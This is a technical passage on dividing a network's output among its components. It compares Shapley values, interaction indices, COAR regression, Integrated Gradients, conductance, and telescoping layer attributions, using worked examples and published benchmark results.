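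In the first game, a backup that switches on and one that responds in proportion give the same payoffs when each head is either present or absent, so they give the same DLA, ablation effects and Shapley values. If the response were proportional, though, a few mild interventions would be enough to predict the result of a stronger one.

### Averaging over damaged networks

Shapley values depend on how later components respond to many ablations at once. When n components are added in random order, the number already present when a given one joins is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. If the players are GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, about 90% of the weight in a head's Shapley value goes to networks missing at least 15 of the other heads.

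The argument for this averaging is that it reveals redundancy. In the first game, ablating either head alone changes nothing, and each head's effect appears only when the other is already missing. The Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 also correctly predict that removing both heads lowers the logit by 1, although neither value predicts the effect of removing its head alone.

Redundancy of this kind is a practical problem. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked models to name the main object in a picture and blocked one attention head at a time from attending to the image. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's logit. They then blocked many heads at once, in many combinations, and estimated each head's contribution from the results.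 Restoring 80% of the logit took fewer heads when they ranked heads by these estimates than when they ranked them by single ablations or by attention to the image.

They also found that cutting the logit below 20% took many more heads than restoring it to 80%, and that the difference grew with model size. A set of heads can therefore be enough to produce an answer and still leave out many others that could have produced it.

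The objection to averaging is that the contexts are artificial. Rushing and Nanda warn that even one ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce, and that some self-repair may be an uninteresting by-product of this. They recommend either freezing LayerNorm during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the norm of the residual stream most. Shapley values depend on ablating many components at once, and even with these precautions, training has not prepared a model to run with half its heads missing.

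How much harm this does depends on the payoff. Inception-v3 stops working when about a tenth of its filters are missing, so in most contexts adding a filter barely changes its accuracy. Including these broken networks in the average then mainly shrinks all the shares, which may be why Neuron Shapley's ranking still did well in removal tests. A logit can keep changing even in a broken network, so artificial contexts can raise a component's share, as the empty stream does for A.

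Averaging only over lightly damaged networks, as Held and Yang did by stopping each removal order halfway, can keep most of the benefit but loses completeness. It still reveals the importance of a head with one backup if that backup is sometimes among the missing heads, but a component with twenty backups would look unimportant.

### Scores for pairs

Another way to expose redundancy is to score pairs of components as well as single ones. The Shapley interaction index of players i and j is

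Iᵢⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

where S runs over the sets that contain neither i nor j. The second bracket is the amount that i adds when j is present minus the amount it adds when j is absent. The index averages this difference over contexts, with weights that sum to 1. In a game with two players there is only one context, the empty set.

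| Game | Shapley values | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads needed | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Either head enough | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 |
| Writer and eraser | 1/2 and −1/2 | −1 |
| A and B | 0.8 and −0.2 | −0.4 |

The first two games have the same Shapley values but different indices. A positive index means that each component adds more when the other is present, and a negative index means that each adds less. Redundancy and erasure both give a negative index, but the Shapley values distinguish them because the eraser's value is negative.

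With two components, their Shapley values and the interaction index are enough to predict every removal, because subtracting half the index from a component's Shapley value gives what that component produces alone. With more components, the index is an average and can hide as much as the Shapley value does. It also leaves out effects that occur only when three or more components act together.

The index can't simply be added to the Shapley values, because they already contain half of each interaction. For A and B, 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 is 0.2, not 0.6.

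Interactions occur in real models too. In the models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that moderate doses to both neurons at once changed the later components by more than the sum of the changes from dosing each alone. Checking every pair of components for such effects takes a lot of computation, though, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs and each pair requires four payoffs in every context. The contexts are also as heavily damaged as those used to compute the Shapley value.

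### Fitting a sum to many ablations

One can also approach the problem from the other end and choose the contributions that best predict ablations. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). For a given input, COAR ablates a random 5% or 10% of the components, records the output, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. It then fits

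output ≈ b + sum of wᵢ over the components i that are present

by ordinary least squares, where wᵢ is component i's contribution and b is a constant.

This regression is close to the one behind SHAP, but it gives weight only to networks with few components removed, and it doesn't have to match the intact network exactly. If each component is removed independently with the same probability, the fitted wᵢ is the average of i's marginal contributions, weighted by how likely each set of other components is to remain. With a 10% chance of removal, A's contribution is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, B's is 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.36, and the intercept b is 0.324.

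| Components present | Actual logit | Sum of Shapley values | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.604 |
| A only | 1 | 0.8 | 0.964 |
| B only | 0 | −0.2 | −0.036 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.324 |

The fitted sum predicts the effect of removing one component to within 0.04, whereas the Shapley values are off by 0.2. Its prediction is far off when every component is removed, a case that almost never occurs in the data it was fitted to. Its contributions of 0.64 and −0.36 also account for only part of the logit, since they sum to 0.28 and the constant term makes up the rest of the prediction.

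Shah and colleagues tested COAR mainly on image classifiers. They ablated components by setting their weights to zero, and measured the output as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. They then compared COAR's predictions with the results of new random ablations. For a network with 2,306 filters trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the filters ablated, 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%. For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters trained on ImageNet, it was 0.65 with 5% ablated. Adding up the effects of ablating each filter separately gave a correlation of only 0.34.

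Single ablations therefore predict joint ones poorly, at least in this network, and contributions averaged over contexts where other components are also ablated predict them better. But even with a correlation of 0.65, a straight line accounts for only about 42% of the variance. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a sum is the wrong form for a network with so many interactions, and are surprised by how well it predicts anyway. They also point out that setting a component's weights to zero shifts the network's activations in a systematic way, so the contributions predict the effect of that shift rather than of truly removing the component. They report that COAR also works with other kinds of ablation and on two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

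COAR's contributions were also used to choose which filters to ablate in the ResNet-50. Ablating eight lowered its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. The contributions were useful for this small intervention even though COAR had fitted them to networks with more than a thousand filters missing. But like the removal tests for Neuron Shapley, this mainly tests whether the contributions rank the right filters highest, not whether their sizes are accurate.

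Kim and colleagues used a version of COAR to estimate the contributions of attention heads, and their fits were considerably better. For each of ten vision-language models, the average R² was above 0.77 and the correlation above 0.88. One likely reason is that their intervention was milder. They replaced only the image part of a head's input with an average, so the model could still process the question normally. The estimated contributions thus predict what happens when heads lose information from the image, which may differ from what happens when the heads are removed entirely.

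## Can integrating along a path give an exact split?

Integrating along any path gives contributions that sum exactly to the change in a network's output, even with the normalisation scale and softmax recomputed at every point. But different paths can divide the same change very differently.

The best-known method of this kind is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed for dividing a prediction among input features. They wanted to fix a weakness of plain gradients. Suppose a network's output rises with its input x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives x no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient all the way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, so it includes the stretch where the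 output was rising:

credit of i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here F is the output and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. When t increases by a small amount dt, feature i moves by (xᵢ − xᵢ′) dt and changes the output by that distance times the partial derivative of F with respect to that feature. These changes sum to the change in F, and adding them up over the whole path gives F(x) − F(x′). The proof requires only that F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere.

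In practice, one computes the gradient at a finite number of points along the path. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the resulting gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output equals the numerical integration error.

### One order, all orders, or everything at once

Adding components one at a time also traces a path. In the A and B example, adding A and then B moves the stream from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4), while adding B first moves it through (0, 4). The Shapley value averages over all such paths. Integrated Gradients uses a single straight path, along which every component grows from zero to its full output at the same rate.

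Sundararajan and colleagues note that economists already had this rule for sharing a project's cost among its participants. It is called the Aumann–Shapley value, after a 1974 theory of games with infinitely many players. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) describes these as games in which each player's contribution is negligible.

As we cut A and B into more equal pieces, the summed Shapley values of each component's pieces approach its Aumann–Shapley value. If we cut each into two and add the four pieces in a random order, the Shapley values of A's pieces sum to 0.960 and those of B's pieces to −0.360, compared with 0.8 and −0.2 for the uncut components. This happens because, with more pieces, about the same fraction of A and of B is present at any moment, so the stream stays close to the straight path.

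The Aumann–Shapley value therefore avoids one of the Shapley value's problems, its dependence on how we group components. If we count B as two components that each write (0, 2), each gets half of B's credit, and A's credit doesn't change.

The two values can disagree strongly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which have baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. The first input is always smaller along the straight path, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs take their actual values. They write that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

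Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but acknowledged that averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, also satisfies their axioms. Lundstrom (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, notes that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms. As with the Shapley value, each proof supports the method only if its axioms are the right ones.

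The choice makes no difference when the output is linear. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* proves that for a linear model with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and removing one input at a time all give the exact Shapley values. The logit in the A and B example is linear in the stream when the normalisation scale is frozen at 5, so all these methods give the DLA terms, 0.6 and 0.

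### A and B on the straight path

With the scale recomputed, the straight path from zero runs into trouble at its very start. If the divisor is simply the stream's length, the logit jumps from 0 to 0.6 as soon as the stream leaves zero, and a jump has no gradient to integrate. Real normalisation layers avoid this by adding a small constant under the root. Call it e, so that the logit of a stream (x₁, x₂) is x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂² + e). On the path the stream is (3t, 4t), and B's credit is

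4 ∫₀¹ −12t² / (25t² + e)^(3/2) dt = −0.384 · (arcsinh(5/√e) − 5/√(25 + e))

Arcsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine. For large numbers it is close to the logarithm of twice the number, so it grows slowly but without limit. A's credit is the logit minus B's credit.

| e | Logit | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 1.10 | −0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.600 | 1.98 | −1.38 |
| 0.00001 | 0.600 | 3.31 | −2.71 |
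| 0.0000000001 | 0.600 | 5.52 | −4.92 |

The credits in every row sum to the logit. Reducing e from 0.01 to 0.00001 hardly changes the logit, but it adds 1.33 to A's credit and subtracts 1.33 from B's. As e shrinks towards zero, the two credits grow without limit in opposite directions. Credits that sum exactly can therefore depend on an arbitrary constant, here one that engineers include only to avoid dividing by zero.

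This happens because normalisation removes the stream's length. Along most of the path the logit stays at 0.6, yet gradient times input is still 0.384 for A and −0.384 for B, so each doubling of the stream's length adds 0.266 to A's credit and subtracts 0.266 from B's. With e = 0.00001, the length doubles more than ten times after the logit rises. If A's and B's outputs were both ten times as large, the logit would still be 0.6, but their credits would be 4.19 and −3.59.

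The Shapley value doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the logits of streams in which each component is fully present or fully absent. With e = 0.00001, it still gives 0.8 and −0.2 to within a millionth.

Numerical integration can also introduce error. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough for their method. With 20 evenly spaced points, ending at the full stream, A gets 1.38 and B gets −1.38, for a total of almost 0. With 300 points they get 2.41 and −2.39, for a total of about 0.02. Both calculations miss most of the rise in the logit, which reaches 90% of its final value in the first 0.13% of the path. A completeness check would reveal this error, but passing it would only confirm the 3.31 and −2.71.

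Another baseline can remove the dependence on e. If B writes (0, 4) on every input and A's average output is (0, 0), only A's output changes along a path from the average stream. A then gets the whole 0.6, which is also its Shapley value under mean ablation. But a nonzero baseline can also assign credit when the logit doesn't change. On a path from half the stream, (1.5, 2), the logit is 0.6 at both ends, but A gets 0.266 and B gets −0.266.

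### Following the input through hidden units

In the example, we scaled the components' outputs directly. One can instead move the network's input along a path and let the components respond, which is how Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended Integrated Gradients to hidden units. They define a unit's conductance as the credit that flows through it on the way from the input to the output. For a unit with activation h, this is

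conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (dh/dt) dt

As the input moves in a straight line, a hidden layer's activations usually follow a curve. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that conductance equals the path integral computed on the hidden layer itself, which makes conductance easier to calculate.

If all information passes through a layer, the conductances of its units sum to the full change in the output. A transformer's attention heads don't form such a layer, because the residual stream also carries information past them. Adding conductances across layers doesn't give an exact split either, because when a later head uses what an early head supplies, the sum counts the same credit for both heads.

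Interpretability researchers often use a shortcut that multiplies a unit's total change in activation by the average gradient along the path, which isn't the same integral as conductance. Suppose the input rises from 0 to 1, a hidden unit squares it, and the output squares the unit's activation. The output rises by 1 and the unit's conductance is 1, but the shortcut gives 2/3. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, call the shortcut "technically mathematically incorrect" but found that the two versions strongly agree on their benchmark of language models.

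### Layers and telescoping sums

Path integration can also divide a probability among layers. Nguyen's method, IG-Lens, integrates through the final normalisation and softmax instead of freezing or skipping them. It applies the logit lens and then softmax to a residual stream vector h, which gives a probability f(h) for a chosen token.

The path begins at a baseline vector, for which Nguyen uses the average hidden state over the positions in the text. It then goes in a straight line to the stream after the first chosen layer, on to the stream after the next one, and so on to the final stream. Each layer gets the integral over the segment that ends at it. But the integral of a gradient along any segment is the value at the end minus the value at the start:

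share of layer j = f(hⱼ) − f(hⱼ₋₁)

where j counts the chosen layers and h₀ is the baseline. When we add up the shares, each intermediate probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they all cancel. What remains is the final probability minus the baseline probability. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

Each layer's share is therefore the difference between two successive logit-lens probabilities. Nguyen's default version computes no gradients and gives the same results with 4 integration steps per segment as with 64. The shares sum exactly to the change in probability only because the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the sum would still be exact if we replaced one of the intermediate streams with a random vector.

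Applying the same subtraction to the logit in the A and B example gives the split for a single order. If A's layer comes first, A gets 1 and B gets −0.4, and if B's layer comes first, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0. This dependence on order is easier to defend for layers than for heads that run in parallel, because the network runs its layers in a fixed order.

The shares also depend on which layers one chooses. Nguyen applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answering "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", using layers 12 to 16. For the word "is", layer 13 has a share of 0.753 and layer 14 a share of 0.188. Leaving out layer 13 would raise layer 14's share to 0.941 without changing the model. For "capital", layer 12 has a share of 0.959, but this covers everything between the baseline and layer 12, including the effect of the eleven layers before it.

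A share measures how much easier the token has become to read from the stream since the last chosen layer. A layer that collects information for later layers to use might therefore get a share of zero. Nguyen proposes a causal test of whether ablating the layer where a prediction first becomes readable lowers its probability more than ablating other layers does, but has not run it. He also mistakenly refers readers who want a layer's total effect to DLA-style decomposition, which measures direct contributions and so also leaves out the layer's effects on later layers.

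### Dividing a block's step

*READ* uses telescoping for logits, but here the integral is useful because it helps divide each block's contribution among the patches of a video. The model is a state-space model, which passes information along a sequence through a running state instead of attention. With the coefficients fixed at the values computed for a given video, the state that goes into the classifier is a sum of vectors, one for each position in the sequence. To turn these vectors into credits, we have to choose a direction in the residual stream along which to measure them.

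The credits sum exactly to the logit when they are computed with the classifier's own direction for the class, as in DLA. However, part of that direction points along the stream itself, and the logit is insensitive to changes in that direction. Across the observed logits, this part was 32 to 44% as long as the whole classifier direction.

In the A and B example, the logit's direction is (1, 0). It splits into (0.36, 0.48), which points along the stream and has 60% of the direction's length, and (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the stream. The dot product with the stream (3, 4) is 3 for the first part and 0 for the second. Dividing 3 by the stream's length, 5, gives the whole logit, 0.6. The logit's entire value therefore comes from the part it is insensitive to, and removing that part removes the total we wanted to divide.

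*READ* avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over the step from the stream before a block to the stream after it. The average gradient, multiplied by the block's output, equals the change in the logit-lens logit across that block. These changes add up to the final logit minus its starting value, and in tests the sum had a median relative error of less than one part in a million. Using the gradient at the final stream for every block recovered only 24 to 35% of the plain sum. The path starts at a learned embedding rather than at zero, the starting point that caused the trouble for A and B.

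The researchers then compared the three directions by restoring parts of a video in order of credit, removing them in the same order, and measuring the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means a better ranking.

| Direction | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier direction | 0.373 | 0.414 |
| Gradient at the final stream | 0.384 | 0.439 |
| Gradient averaged over each step | 0.390 | 0.452 |

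Averaging the gradient helps slightly on both video datasets. When the researchers ranked whole frames instead of patches, the classifier direction did slightly better on Something-Something v2 (0.156 against 0.154). In a separate comparison on Kinetics-400, ordinary Integrated Gradients on the video input scored 0.245, *READ* scored 0.452, and a form of relevance propagation designed for these models scored 0.547.

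The finished map is no longer an exact split. *READ* keeps only the 96 strongest channels in each block, reduces the credit of patches on which blocks disagree, and treats each block's output as passing through later blocks unchanged. *READ* acknowledges that the result does not exactly decompose the logit across the whole network.

### How well do path methods rank heads and MLP blocks?

Arora and colleagues compared path methods with several alternatives on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of model and task. The four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks include the "Mary" and "Bob" task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each test uses a pair of prompts with different answers.

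A method first scores every attention head, every MLP block and the input embedding. The test then keeps the highest-scoring components and replaces the activations of the others with those from the second prompt. *Faithfulness* is the logit difference between the two answers, rescaled to be 0 when no components are kept and 1 when all are. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the fraction of components kept, from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25.

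A higher CPR doesn't always mean a better account of the original model. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so a ranking can score above 1 if it leaves out components that oppose the correct answer. Arora and colleagues also point out that large sets of components account for most of the area, so they added a measure called compactness. It counts how often the model's output still favors the original answer, with more weight on small sets. The table shows averages on the benchmark's validation prompts.

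| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP (relevance propagation with frozen attention weights) | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients, shortcut version, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Conductance | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients, shortcut version, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| DBM (a learned mask) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

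Integrating along a path is clearly better than using the gradient at one point. Going from 5 to 10 steps raised CPR from 0.82 to 1.30, but 30 steps gave no further improvement (1.29). Conductance used about as much computation as the 5-step version, so its low score may be due to too few steps rather than a flaw in its definition.

Relevance propagation did much better when credit could pass through the attention softmax, as it does in AttnLRP. You et al. found the opposite for single sentences, but they scored input tokens in a small classifier. The benchmark scores components, including heads that work by changing where later heads attend. A method that freezes the attention weights ignores this effect.

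At each training step, Matryoshka Attribution picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the activations of the rest, and adjusts the scores it uses to rank components so that the model retains its original answer. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step, on average, gives a version of Integrated Gradients that weights the middle of the path most heavily and subtracts the average score. When they collected these gradients without updating the scores, CPR was 1.33, about the same as for Integrated Gradients. The improvement to 2.06 therefore comes from updating the scores during training, which lets each component's score depend on which other components are likely to be present.

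It also had higher CPR than Integrated Gradients on all 12 combinations in the public test set. Some advantage is unsurprising because its training objective closely resembles the test. It leads 10-step Integrated Gradients by only 0.01 on compactness.

The method that ranks components best on this benchmark does not divide the logit among them. Adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the sum of the scores is arbitrary. Arora and colleagues note that the method is therefore exempt from the proof by Bilodeau and co-workers, which covers methods whose credits are both complete and linear.

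The weakness of CPR is more obvious with smaller components. Arora and colleagues also ranked individual MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on eight grammar and arithmetic tasks. Matryoshka Attribution had CPR scores between 4.41 and 8.21, so the reduced networks favoured the correct answer several times as strongly as the full model did. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.99 and 1.94, but it matched or beat Matryoshka Attribution on compactness in all eight tasks.
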